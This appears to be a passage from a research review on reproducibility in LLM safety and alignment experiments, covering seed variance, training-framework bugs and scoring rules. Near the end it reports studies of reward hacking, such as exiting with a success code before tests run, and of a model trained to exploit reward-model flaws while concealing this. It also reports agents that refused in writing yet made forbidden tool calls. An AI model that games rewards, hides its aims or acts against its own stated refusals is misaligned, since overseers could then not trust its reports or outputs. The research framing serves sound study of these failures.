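Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined both kinds of seed on a safety benchmark. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each pairing of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, giving 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests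 from SORRY-Bench and measured harmfulness as the share that a model fulfilled.

Changing the training seed changed the harmfulness score considerably. Across five runs of Llama trained for four epochs on Dolly, with identical data and hyperparameters, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Responses were sampled at temperature 0.7, so the scores also include decoding noise. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, independent sampling can contribute a standard deviation of at most 2 points. A 9-point range across five runs suggests a total standard deviation of about 4 points, so the training seed probably accounts for most of the variation. This was the widest spread that Fraser and colleagues found, so it overstates the typical case.

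The same model also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. When asked to insult a group of foreign students, one of the Llama models rebuked the user in one sample and produced xenophobic abuse in another. Results from five repeated tests of the same model generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

The main effects were large enough to be clear despite this noise. Fine-tuning on either dataset's original answers substantially raised harmfulness in every combination, while training Llama on its own answers raised it far less. Smaller effects were less certain. For example, a higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

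The two sources of noise call for different remedies. If $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation from training seeds and $\sigma_D$ the one from decoding seeds, the average over $n$ trained models with $m$ tests each has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{n\,m}.$$

If $\sigma_T = 3.5$ and $\sigma_D = 2$ points, which roughly fits the extreme case above, testing one model ten times leaves a standard error of 3.6 points. The repeated tests can make the result look precise, but they do not average out the larger source of error, $\sigma_T$. Testing five models once each lowers the standard error to 1.8 points, and testing each of them ten times lowers it only to 1.6.

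### How many training runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, $\delta$, and the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs per method is then about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

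The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 16 runs per method. An exact calculation for the t-test gives 17, because the researcher also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the runs. The table uses the exact calculation in reverse, to find the smallest gap that a given number of runs can detect.

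| Training runs per method | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 17 | 1.0 |

If the standard deviation is 4 points, as estimated from the case with the widest spread in Fraser and colleagues' results, five runs per method would be enough to reliably detect an 8-point difference in harmful answers. Detecting a 4-point difference would again take about 16 runs per method.

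Repeating runs takes a lot of compute. Mahadik and colleagues' 18 DPO runs at 4 billion parameters took 1,787 GPU-hours of training, or about 99 each. At that rate, 16 runs for each of two methods would take nearly 3,200 GPU-hours, almost twice as much as the whole grid of settings. Few researchers will use that much compute, but those who do fewer runs can calculate the smallest gap their runs could detect and report it with the result, so that readers don't mistake "no significant difference" for equivalence.

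### When only one run is affordable

With one training run per method, a researcher can still compare the two finished models well by testing each at least ten times and reporting which gives fewer harmful answers. The conclusion should be about these two models, not the training methods. Several checkpoints from one run can't replace runs with different seeds, because the checkpoints share the same data order and other chance effects of that run.

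An estimate of the noise from another setup helps to judge whether the methods might explain a gap between two single runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times4 = 5.7$ points, and chance alone keeps it within 11 points in 95 per cent of cases. A gap of 5 points could therefore easily be chance, while a gap of 20 would be hard to attribute to the seed. The estimate should come from a setup as similar as possible, ideally several runs of a smaller model from the same family. Such runs can indicate how noisy training is, but they should not be used to choose settings for the large model, given the reversed rankings that Mahadik and colleagues found.

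If there is only enough compute for one full run of each method, the researcher can choose settings from short runs of the target model, using the same number of short runs for each method, and fix those settings before looking at any test score. If even the short runs take too much compute, each method can use the settings its developers recommend for the most similar model and dataset, and the paper should report that neither method was tuned.

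It may also be better to test fewer models and repeat the runs. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five different models against five runs of one model. The five repeated runs are usually better evidence that one method is safer than another because, although they cover only one model, they give some idea of whether the difference would appear again.

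## What a shared framework fixes and what it can hide

Running methods A and B in the same framework removes many accidental differences, because both runs use the same code to load data, read settings and save models. If a mistake in that code lowers both scores equally, the ranking doesn't change. But many mistakes affect only one kind of training, and then everyone who runs the comparison in that framework gets the same wrong ranking.

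### The case for one interface

A common interface saves researchers from writing separate code for each method. Someone who compares PPO in one library with GRPO in another has to prepare the data, connect the reward and write a scoring script for each library. Any of these steps can introduce a difference that neither configuration records.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues argue that when every trainer has its own reward code, it is hard to check which rewards an experiment used. AlignTune keeps 43 reward functions in one registry. A researcher can combine several of them, for example with weights of 0.3 for length, 0.4 for sentiment and 0.3 for safety, and use the same combination with different algorithms. AlignTune also scores all the trained models with the same evaluation code.

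*AUTOALIGN* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds three published alignment methods in a shared toolkit. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own harmful answers according to written principles and then learns from the revisions. On the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, the score of Mistral v0.1 rose from 0.54 to 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.86 after DPO. Having these baselines in one place is useful, but they are not exact copies. Lu and colleagues adjusted some settings to suit current models and used DPO where the original method used reinforcement learning. A method that beats "Constitutional AI" in this toolkit therefore may not beat the original.

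An interface can also look more uniform than the software behind it. In Training Hub, which Red Hat introduced in November 2025, each algorithm is a Python function, and the functions share arguments such as the learning rate and batch size. But the algorithms run on different libraries. Supervised fine-tuning uses InstructLab Training, and GRPO uses verl. Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT), which changes the weights only in directions that matter little for what the model already knows, uses Mini Trainer. Replacing `sft` with `osft` in a script therefore changes the backend as well as the method.

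Researchers can measure how much this matters. According to Red Hat, OSFT with its main ratio set to 1.0 is effectively ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. If its scores over several seeds differ from those of `sft` with the same settings, the difference probably comes from the software.

### Why TRL repeats its code

TRL's developers have taken the opposite approach. In the post announcing version 1.0, Hugging Face explains that TRL now implements more than 75 post-training methods and that its developers deliberately keep shared building blocks to a minimum. Their main example is the reward model, which looked essential in PPO. DPO did without it, and GRPO often replaces it with a program that checks answers, so any framework designed around the original reward model would have become obsolete twice. They also admit that hardly anyone used their own "Judge" class, which was meant to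 unify ways of scoring outputs.

TRL therefore has separate trainers for DPO and for KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The code for GRPO and for RLOO, a closely related method, matches almost line for line, so anyone comparing the two can put the files side by side and see what differs. A mistake in one trainer also stays in that trainer. But developers have to repeat every correction in each copy, and if they miss one, two methods will differ for a reason unrelated to their design.

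Version 1.0 also divides the library into a stable and an experimental part. The stable part includes the trainers for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward models, RLOO and GRPO. It follows semantic versioning, so changes that break users' code have to wait for a new major version, such as 2.0. Experimental trainers, including KTO's at the time of the post, can change in any release. A trainer moves to the stable part depending on how much people use the method relative to the work of maintaining it, so a method in the stable part has not necessarily been shown to work well.

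Using a shared framework doesn't guarantee identical scores. TRL's default KL correction for GRPO seems to have changed after version 1.6.0, so researchers still have to pin the exact release.

### A memory setting that changed the loss

Separate trainers can still inherit a bug from the code they share. TRL's trainers build on the general `Trainer` class in Transformers, which was found in October 2024 to average the loss incorrectly.

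A whole batch often does not fit in GPU memory. The software then splits it into micro-batches, computes the gradient for each and adds the gradients up before changing the weights. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once. Suppose there are $K$ micro-batches, and micro-batch $k$ has $n_k$ response tokens with a total loss of $\ell_k$. The correct loss divides by all the tokens together, whereas the faulty code took the mean of each micro-batch and then averaged the means:

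$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_k \ell_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\ell_k}{n_k}.$$

Suppose a batch contains a refusal of 20 tokens and a helpful answer of 380. If they are processed together, all 400 tokens have equal weight, so the refusal has 5 per cent of the total. If they are processed as two micro-batches, the refusal has 50 per cent. A researcher who split the batch only to save memory would give the refusal ten times as much weight, and the trained model might refuse more often. Larger micro-batches weaken the effect, because long and short responses partly average out within each one.

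DPO is largely unaffected by this fault because its loss averages over preference pairs, and micro-batches normally hold equal numbers of pairs. In a comparison of supervised fine-tuning with DPO, the fault would therefore distort only the supervised run, even if both runs used the same framework and accumulation setting.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) publicised the problem on 15 October and credited its first discovery to someone in 2021. A reply to an earlier GitHub report, *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used*, had agreed that the description was correct. But the fault remained because each model class computed its own loss and had no access to the other micro-batches.

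To see whether the fault mattered, Unsloth trained adapters with the same total batch of 16, split into different numbers of micro-batches. As the number of micro-batches grew, the distance between the resulting weights and those from an undivided batch rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286. Rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. The fault changed the weights, but these distances don't measure its effect on the model's behaviour.

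In Unsloth's tests, more accumulation always meant a higher training loss, but this isn't true in general. Unsloth's proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the refusal in the example has a loss of 0.5 per token and the helpful answer 1.0, the correct loss is 0.975 and the faulty loss is lower, at 0.75. Someone checking for an unusually high loss could therefore miss the fault.

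### Where the fault was and who corrected it

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published a day after Unsloth's post, announced that `Trainer` would divide the loss by the total number of non-padding tokens across all the micro-batches. The change would reach the most popular models first, so for a while whether a run was correct could depend on which model was being trained.

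The same error arises when several GPUs share a batch, as with TRL's `bnpo` option. An exact correction requires the GPUs to exchange their token counts, which adds communication time (muellerzr, 2024, *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*). muellerzr, who worked on the Transformers fix, found that results were extremely close without this exchange and let users choose whether to enable it.

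PyTorch's fine-tuning library torchtune had the same fault, even though it had a test for gradient accumulation. That test used samples of equal length, for which both formulas give the same answer (ebsmothers, 2024, *Normalize CE loss by total number of (non-padding) tokens*). The new tests use unequal lengths.

*Tulu 3* (2024) found the averaging fault after models trained in its own framework performed differently from models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips. The paper attributes most of the gap to this fault. The developers switched to a summed loss, which has no denominator, and searched for a new learning rate to suit it.

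| Library | Correction of the averaging fault |
|---|---|
| Unsloth | 15 October 2024 |
| Transformers | from October 2024, popular models first |
| torchtune | 25 October 2024 |
| verl | November 2025 |
| OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory | none by April 2026 |

The last two rows come from *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), which traces the fault to pretraining code. That code packs texts together so that every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, which makes averaging the means harmless. Developers kept averaging the means in fine-tuning, where lengths vary.

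### A fault that weakened published baselines

Limozin and colleagues also found a more damaging fault in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many GPUs. DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by keeping the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory. From September 2024, when users combined this option with gradient accumulation in certain modes, DeepSpeed passed on only the first micro-batch's gradients, so with eight micro-batches it would process all eight but update the model using only the first. The fault could affect TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, since all three can run on DeepSpeed.

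To separate the two faults, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same worked solutions in OpenRLHF with different corrections, then in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. The table gives the mean over six benchmarks and the standard deviation over three training seeds.

| Supervised fine-tuning in | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, averaging corrected | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
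| OpenRLHF, optimiser corrected | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both corrected | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimiser fault lowered scores by about 5 points, far more than variation between seeds can explain. Fixing the averaging adds 0.8 points by itself and 0.6 once the optimiser is also fixed. Three seeds are too few to distinguish either gain from noise, so the averaging fault, which received much attention in 2024, may have had little effect on scores in this setup.

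The optimiser fault matters because several papers had used such supervised runs as baselines for "mixed-policy" methods, which blend supervised and reinforcement learning. The new methods ran in verl and were unaffected, but their baselines ran in OpenRLHF or, in one case, LLaMA-Factory. After the corrections, supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO averaged 57.0 on mathematics, above the best published mixed-policy score of 53.2. On tests outside mathematics, that mixed-policy method still scored higher, with 62.5 against 59.9 for supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

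This is strong evidence that the published baselines were too weak, but weaker evidence about how the methods rank. Most of the mixed-policy scores come from the original papers. Limozin and colleagues reran only two methods, with one seed each, and one scored 46.3 instead of the 50.1 its developers had reported. They also couldn't confirm every baseline's settings, because one team had not released its configuration and another had not described its own. The baseline for the best mixed-policy method was weak for a different reason. It used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large. Changing those settings raised its score by 5.5 points, about as much as fixing both bugs in OpenRLHF.

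The fault may also have led researchers to a wrong conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier papers reported that it could not follow the full system prompt, so they used a simpler one. After correct supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the full prompt without difficulty.

Similar mistakes can appear when two libraries each apply the same correction. mmathew23, a collaborator on Unsloth, found that with Transformers 4.57 the training loss for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 came out too small. Unsloth had already scaled the loss for gradient accumulation, and `Trainer` then scaled it again. With eight micro-batches, the loss would be an eighth of its proper size. Adam largely cancels a constant factor like this, so the error may have affected the logged loss more than the trained model.

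### Agreement between related programs

When two programs give the same result, their agreement can rule out only faults in code they don't share. Unsloth builds directly on TRL's trainers, as Hugging Face points out. If TRL's GRPO loss weighted tokens wrongly, Unsloth would probably repeat the error, and AlignTune's two backends, TRL and Unsloth, would agree on a wrong result. Their agreement is still useful evidence that Unsloth's faster model code hasn't broken anything.

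Other libraries also share code. Axolotl, another fine-tuning tool, builds on TRL, and LLaMA-Factory uses TRL for DPO, KTO and PPO. Lu and colleagues adapted AutoAlign's basic training classes from TRL and Transformers. OpenRLHF has its own trainers, but both it and TRL can use DeepSpeed.

Comparing TRL with verl is a better check because verl has its own trainers and does not use DeepSpeed. Even so, both use PyTorch and can generate text with vLLM. Separately written programs can also share a mistaken assumption. Early versions of verl had the same averaging fault as OpenRLHF, so comparing the two at that time would not have exposed it.

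Having many users doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a fault. Pan screened 7,075 issues and discussions from seven frameworks and found 48 in which users reported a training failure. In 23 of these, the user described a collapse without naming a cause. A fault that takes 5 points off a baseline doesn't look like a failure. The DeepSpeed fault went uncorrected for well over a year.

### Which baselines a framework makes easy

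Frameworks also affect which methods researchers compare against. A baseline that requires changing one setting is much more likely to appear in a paper than one that requires a week of programming. Pan measured how many new methods are included in seven frameworks: verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo RL, AReaL, ROLL and slime. All seven are public, offer several reinforcement learning algorithms and have at least 2,000 stars on GitHub.

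Pan counted 1,598 general methods by sorting 6,939 papers on reinforcement learning and language models by title and abstract, then searched the frameworks' code histories to see which of these methods had reached the main version of the code. Only 37 (2.3 per cent) had done so in at least one framework, and 7 had in three or more. Among papers from 2025, which had at least nine months to be adopted, the share was 4 per cent.

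The number of papers per quarter rose from 72 to 386, but frameworks adopted only 5 to 7 methods from each quarter's papers within 180 days.

Framework maintainers rarely rejected a method in public. They declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 omitted methods, and 96 per cent of the omitted methods had no thread citing the paper. Releasing code made no visible difference to inclusion, since 44 per cent of papers on both included and omitted methods came with code. But 41 per cent of papers on included methods reported training a model of at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10 per cent of a random sample of papers on omitted methods. Also, 29 per cent of included methods changed just one coefficient, limit or weight in an existing loss, compared with 9 per cent of omitted methods.

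These are associations in a small sample of 31 included papers and 150 others. The labels are based on abstracts, which can omit a method that the paper describes, although a manual check of 200 papers matched 188 of the labels. Pan may also have missed methods that are not among the frameworks' listed options. Adding four more frameworks would have raised the rate only to 2.4 per cent. The study counts the methods that frameworks contain, not the methods that people use, and because it concerns reinforcement learning, it provides little evidence about the many variants of DPO.

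The baselines built into frameworks are not a representative sample of published methods. The frameworks included only 4 of the 554 methods that change how responses are sampled or how credit is divided among tokens. A researcher who proposes another method of this kind and uses only built-in baselines will mostly test it against methods that do something else. Implementing the closest competitor by hand gives a more relevant test, but the new code will lack the months of corrections that the built-in methods have had. Reproducing one of the competitor's published results first would help show that the new code works.

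### Training on someone else's servers

Managed services can hide more than shared frameworks because the provider runs the training software. Tinker, a cloud service from Thinking Machines Lab, offers low-level operations and leaves the algorithm to the user. A researcher can therefore inspect and publish the loss and the training loop, but not the code or hardware that computes the gradients.

This arrangement helps a comparison because both methods run on the same professionally maintained system, which another laboratory can use without owning similar GPUs. The main risk is that the operator may change the software between the runs of method A and method B. A lock file can't prevent this, and an outside researcher can't return to the old version.

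Documentation helps when it covers details such as gradient accumulation. On Fireworks AI's training service, the user chooses how to normalise accumulated gradients when requesting an update, and the default divides by the total number of tokens. A user can check this without seeing the service's code by sending 16 responses of very different lengths in one call and requesting one update, then restoring the starting weights and doing the same with the responses split across four calls. The two resulting models should give nearly the same log-probabilities to a fixed set of texts. A framework with the averaging fault or DeepSpeed's lost gradients would fail this test.

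Researchers can guard against silent updates by alternating runs of A and B instead of finishing all of A's first. They can also repeat a short reference run at intervals. If its results differ from the original by more than the usual noise, the operator has probably changed something.

### A second implementation for the decisive result

A sensible rule is to use one framework for the main comparison and a second, independent implementation to check the result on which the paper's conclusion depends. Researchers can do the tuning, the smaller experiments and most of the seeds in the main framework. They need the second only to check whether method A still leads.

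The case of the mixed-policy papers suggests checking the baseline first. Supervised training takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, and a few supervised runs in verl before the main experiments would have exposed the problem.

Repeating the full comparison in the second framework requires enough runs to detect A's lead. If the lead is small compared with the variation between seeds, those runs may take as much compute as the original comparison. It may then be better to compare gradients on a small fixed batch and limit the claim to the framework used.

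The second implementation should share as little as possible of the code that computes the loss and applies the update. To check this, the researcher has to look at which trainer classes the code inherits as well as which packages are installed. Moving from TRL to Unsloth or Axolotl would not be enough, because both build on TRL's trainer classes. The researcher also has to match the settings by hand.

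If A leads in one framework but not in the other, averaging the results would hide the problem. The researcher should run the fixed-batch test in both frameworks, using responses of unequal length, with and without gradient accumulation. If the test reveals a bug, the researcher should repeat the affected runs. If nobody can find the cause, the researcher should report both results and claim only that A did better in the first framework.

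## Scoring by a declared rule and publishing what another lab needs

Even when two frameworks rank the models the same way on safety, the published figure depends on how the researchers score the models' answers. Suppose they give 1,000 risky prompts to a model trained with method A and to another trained with method B. Model A gives 90 harmful answers, and on another 100 prompts the software times out and records nothing. Model B gives 95 harmful answers and never times out. If the researchers count the blanks as harmless, A's harmful-answer rate is 9.0 per cent and B's is 9.5. If they leave the blanks out, A's rate is 90 out of 900, or 10.0 per cent, and B looks safer.

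The reporting rule is the procedure that turns recorded outputs into a score. It covers the judge, the cut-off for calling an answer harmful, the treatment of blanks and refusals, and the averaging method.

### One set of answers, several misalignment rates

Research on emergent misalignment shows how much these choices matter. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers usually have a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They commonly count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

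Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers several times, changing the judge and whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Developers of a new training method would probably call a reduction of that size a success.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items for eight kinds of misbehaviour. A judge that gives a single score may give a different one on the next run, so EMERGE averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. It also uses two judges from different developers.

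Refusals need their own scoring rule. Suppose a model gives 1,000 coherent responses, of which 600 are refusals and 40 are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 4 per cent if refusals are included in the denominator and 10 per cent if they aren't. EMERGE includes them for behaviours such as dangerous content, where refusing is the right response, but excludes them for behaviours such as hallucination, where a refusal makes no factual claim to check. Both choices are reasonable, so readers can't guess which one a paper used.

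Domingues and colleagues also test three coherence cut-offs and five misalignment cut-offs. With two judges, that makes 30 possible scores for the same answers. A researcher who looked at all 30 and reported the most favourable would gain an unfair advantage, though a smaller one than from reporting the best of many training runs, because scores based on the same answers tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the rule before scoring anything and reporting the results under the other rules as a check.

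Changing the judge does not always change the ranking of methods much. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine DPO settings with two judges, the rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the smallest model's answers were too similar in quality to tell apart. A second judge is therefore most useful when the methods perform similarly.

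### What 50 repositories do with failed runs

The best-known scoring dispute, in 2023, concerned MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The same LLaMA-65B weights scored 63.7 with Berkeley's evaluation code and 48.8 with EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. The two programs used different prompt templates and extracted answers differently. The different prompts may have changed the model's outputs, and neither group had published the records needed to separate that effect from the effect of answer extraction.

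Masters and colleagues examined how common such problems are in *Rollout Cards*, published in May 2026. They read the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluation, each at a fixed commit, to see what happens when a run crashes, times out or produces something the scorer can't read. None of the 50 reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Eleven silently fold serious failures into the score, 31 drop failures without a visible count, and 9 log them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because one repository handles two of its tests differently.)

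The sample is not random, so it can't show how common the practice is in all agent research. But it includes TRL, verl, OpenRLHF and lm-evaluation-harness, which many alignment researchers use. Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library, comes closest to a good example because it raises an error by default when a test item fails. Users can turn this off, and the library then gives no count of failures by type.

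Judge failures are a particular problem in safety tests. If a judge's reply doesn't contain a readable score, FastChat's code for MT-Bench records −1 and leaves the answer out of the average, while the evaluation tool promptfoo gives the answer a score of zero. If a judge refused to grade the most harmful answers because of their content, FastChat's rule would remove a model's worst answers from its average and make the model look safer, while promptfoo's rule would count them as failures.

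Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies between reporting rules: 22 in task success, 9 in costs or token counts, and 6 in timing. For example, TRL's step timer covers only the gradient computation and the weight update, whereas verl's covers the whole step. The two measurements can differ by up to a factor of five when generation takes most of the time, which would distort a comparison at equal compute.

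The 37 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Only five are classed as re-scoring the same output, and four of those concern tokens or costs. The fifth compares two software-repair agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, which both use GPT-4o but submit different repairs. Their scores differ by 15.6 points. SWE-agent submitted nothing on 50 of the 500 tasks and Agentless nothing on 4, and excluding those tasks reduces the gap to 13.3 points. The rule for counting tasks with no submission therefore explains 2.3 points, and the rest presumably comes from differences between the agents.

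### Re-grading saved outputs

A separate experiment by Masters and colleagues gives better evidence. They applied different scoring rules to public archives of model outputs without rerunning any models.

| Test | Rules compared | Difference in score, points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | alternative scoring code | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | alternative scoring code | 1.0 |
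| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | missing repairs counted as failures or left out | 2.3, in the gap between two agents |
| BrowseComp (web research) | fixed rules or a judge model | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | final state of the database or the tool calls made | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (data science contests) | above the median or gold medal only | 20.9 |

The largest difference, on MLE-Bench, is the least surprising: 34.2 per cent of submissions beat the median and 13.3 per cent would have won gold. These are different achievements, and readers would confuse them only if a paper called both a "pass rate". The result on τ-bench is more troubling, because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent did what the customer needed, yet changing the rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

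Scores on short answers barely changed, while some scores for agents changed a great deal. A plausible explanation is that an agent's run contains many actions, so the scorer has more decisions to make about what counts. But six tests, chosen because their archives were available, can't establish a general pattern.

Saved runs also let others ask questions that the original researchers did not. GAP, a benchmark for agents that use tools, comes with separate labels for what the agent wrote and what it did. Among 4,855 responses whose text was labelled safe, Masters and colleagues found 1,002 (20.6 per cent) in which the agent had made a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those, the agent had also refused in writing. Researchers can find such cases only if the tool calls are saved along with the text.

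### What a rollout card contains

The proposed remedy is to publish a bundle called a rollout card. Its core is a record of each run, with the task, the model's messages and tool calls, the results returned, the timing and the final status. Failed runs stay in the record, marked as failed.

The second component, a registry of reporting rules, gives the version and settings of each scoring script. Each rule has a "drops manifest", a list of what the score left out. In the example with methods A and B, the registry would name the judge and cut-off, and the manifest would list A's 100 blank answers if the rule excluded them. The manifest would also show that the script had read the written answers but not the tool calls. If the researchers had to remove text for privacy or licensing reasons, the card records what they removed and why.

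The reference software automatically logs which fields a scoring script reads. Authors have to declare any other information lost in scoring, such as the order of two steps that a script merges. Researchers can still choose a favourable rule, but a card lets readers try another one.

Ordinary question answering needs little storage. In the published cards, a run takes 1.8 kilobytes for MMLU, 91 kilobytes for τ-bench and about 4 megabytes for MAESTRO, a collection of detailed multi-agent logs. Testing ten models on 440 unsafe requests, with ten samples each, gives 44,000 answers. At 5 kilobytes each, they would take up 220 megabytes, but if each were as large as a MAESTRO run, they would take up nearly 180 gigabytes. Someone also has to write a converter for each new type of log, and Masters and colleagues did not record how long the conversions took.

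They have published 21 card exports, all of which they made from other groups' data. As of December 2026, no outside group seems to have adopted the format. That is a short time for a new standard, but earlier reporting forms have fared poorly too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, attribute the earlier forms' poor record partly to having to re-enter the same information by hand. Their system collects it automatically from existing databases.

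Across about 102,000 published results, that system found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Some of the missing settings may appear in papers that the databases don't cover. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have no second result for comparison.

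### What to release, in order

A laboratory doesn't need a new standard to publish the same information. The list below follows a run from its code to its score.

| | Item | What a reader can detect with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code commit | changes to the loss or data handling that the paper omits |
| 2 | Resolved configuration | defaults that differ between the methods |
| 3 | Package lock file or container | known library faults, such as DeepSpeed's lost gradients |
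| 4 | Data and model revisions | different training examples or starting weights under the same name |
| 5 | Chat template | a system message used in training but missing from the test |
| 6 | Training and decoding seeds | five tests of one model presented as five training runs |
| 7 | Hardware, including the number of GPUs | a batch size or averaging rule that changed with the number of devices |
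| 8 | Every tuning trial, including failures | unequal tuning budgets, or a best value at the edge of the range |
| 9 | Raw outputs, including blanks | empty answers that count as harmless, or failures left out of the score |
| 10 | Judge version and prompt, with the scoring script | a favourable cut-off, or a judge that also labelled the training data |

Software can write most of the first seven items automatically, and apart from container images they take up little space. Tuning trials need more organisation, but Mahadik and colleagues released the configurations, scores and costs from their whole DPO sweep. The last item can reveal a problem unrelated to randomness. In some of their experiments, Oh and colleagues used the same GPT-5 models to label preferences and to judge the results. They disclose this, but if a paper didn't, its readers would not know that the model had been trained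 on its judge's own preferences.

If a lab can release only part of the list, the raw outputs and the scoring details are probably the most useful. Anyone can re-score the outputs without training a model, whereas the training code is of little use to a group without enough GPUs. The release should also include the judge model's replies, because a commercial judge may no longer be available a year later.

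Trained checkpoints are a valuable addition to saved answers because they let others test the model on prompts that the original researchers didn't choose.

### When weights, data or code stay private

Many alignment results come from companies that don't release their models. What outsiders can check then depends on the kind of access they have.

| Access | What outsiders can check | What they still can't check |
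|---|---|---|
| Published scores | the arithmetic and error bars | almost everything else |
| Raw outputs and scoring script | the reporting rule and the treatment of failures | whether the file is complete |
| Queries to both models | behaviour on new prompts | why the two models differ |
| A fine-tuning service | whether a further round of training has the claimed effect | the provider's software and, often, intermediate checkpoints |
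| Weights of both models | log-probabilities and behaviour under other software | whether retraining would give the same difference |

Query access often isn't enough to compare training methods, because a company usually offers only its finished product. If that product was trained with method A, outsiders who want to compare A with method B also need the model trained with B, which the company may have deleted.

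A fine-tuning service can be enough to test some claims. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o without having its weights. On open models, they could stop training before the misalignment appeared. OpenAI's service gave them no intermediate checkpoints, so they lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment.

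Companies can also build an open substitute for a closed model. In 2025 Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models while concealing this aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model and its datasets on Anthropic's blog, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Outsiders can use it to test auditing methods, but not to verify what happened with the original model. The replication also isn't independent, because the company that ran the first study published it.

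Companies and researchers withhold material for several reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Publishing a model's full answers to safety-test questions about biological or chemical weapons could help someone build one. Published test prompts can also end up in later models' training data and make those models look safer than they are. Logs of real users raise privacy problems.

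These are good reasons for withholding particular items, but they don't cover everything companies leave out. Publishing a sampling temperature, for example, seems unlikely to endanger anyone. Reuel and colleagues found that where a developer and an outside group had both reported results, the outside groups had given 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers none.

Redaction also needs care, because the most dangerous answers are often the ones that determine a safety score. A laboratory could publish a row for every prompt, with the judge's rating and the tool-call labels, and remove only the dangerous text. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the complete file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor later given the full answers in confidence can then confirm that the published score is based on them. The hash can't show that the laboratory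 included every run.

### Rebuilding Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment

A study by the UK AI Security Institute shows how much outsiders have to reconstruct when a company keeps its systems private. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model became broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack on programming tasks. Reward hacking means earning the reward without solving the task, for instance by ending the program with a success code before the tests run.

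In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) wanted to study the cause but did not have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. The table shows what they used instead.

| Part of the experiment | What the replicators used |
|---|---|
| Models | two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS |
| Tasks | public programming problems with three deliberate loopholes |
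| Training | DAPO, in a modified version of TRL |
| Knowledge of the loopholes | about 70,000 newly generated documents, or a description in the prompt |
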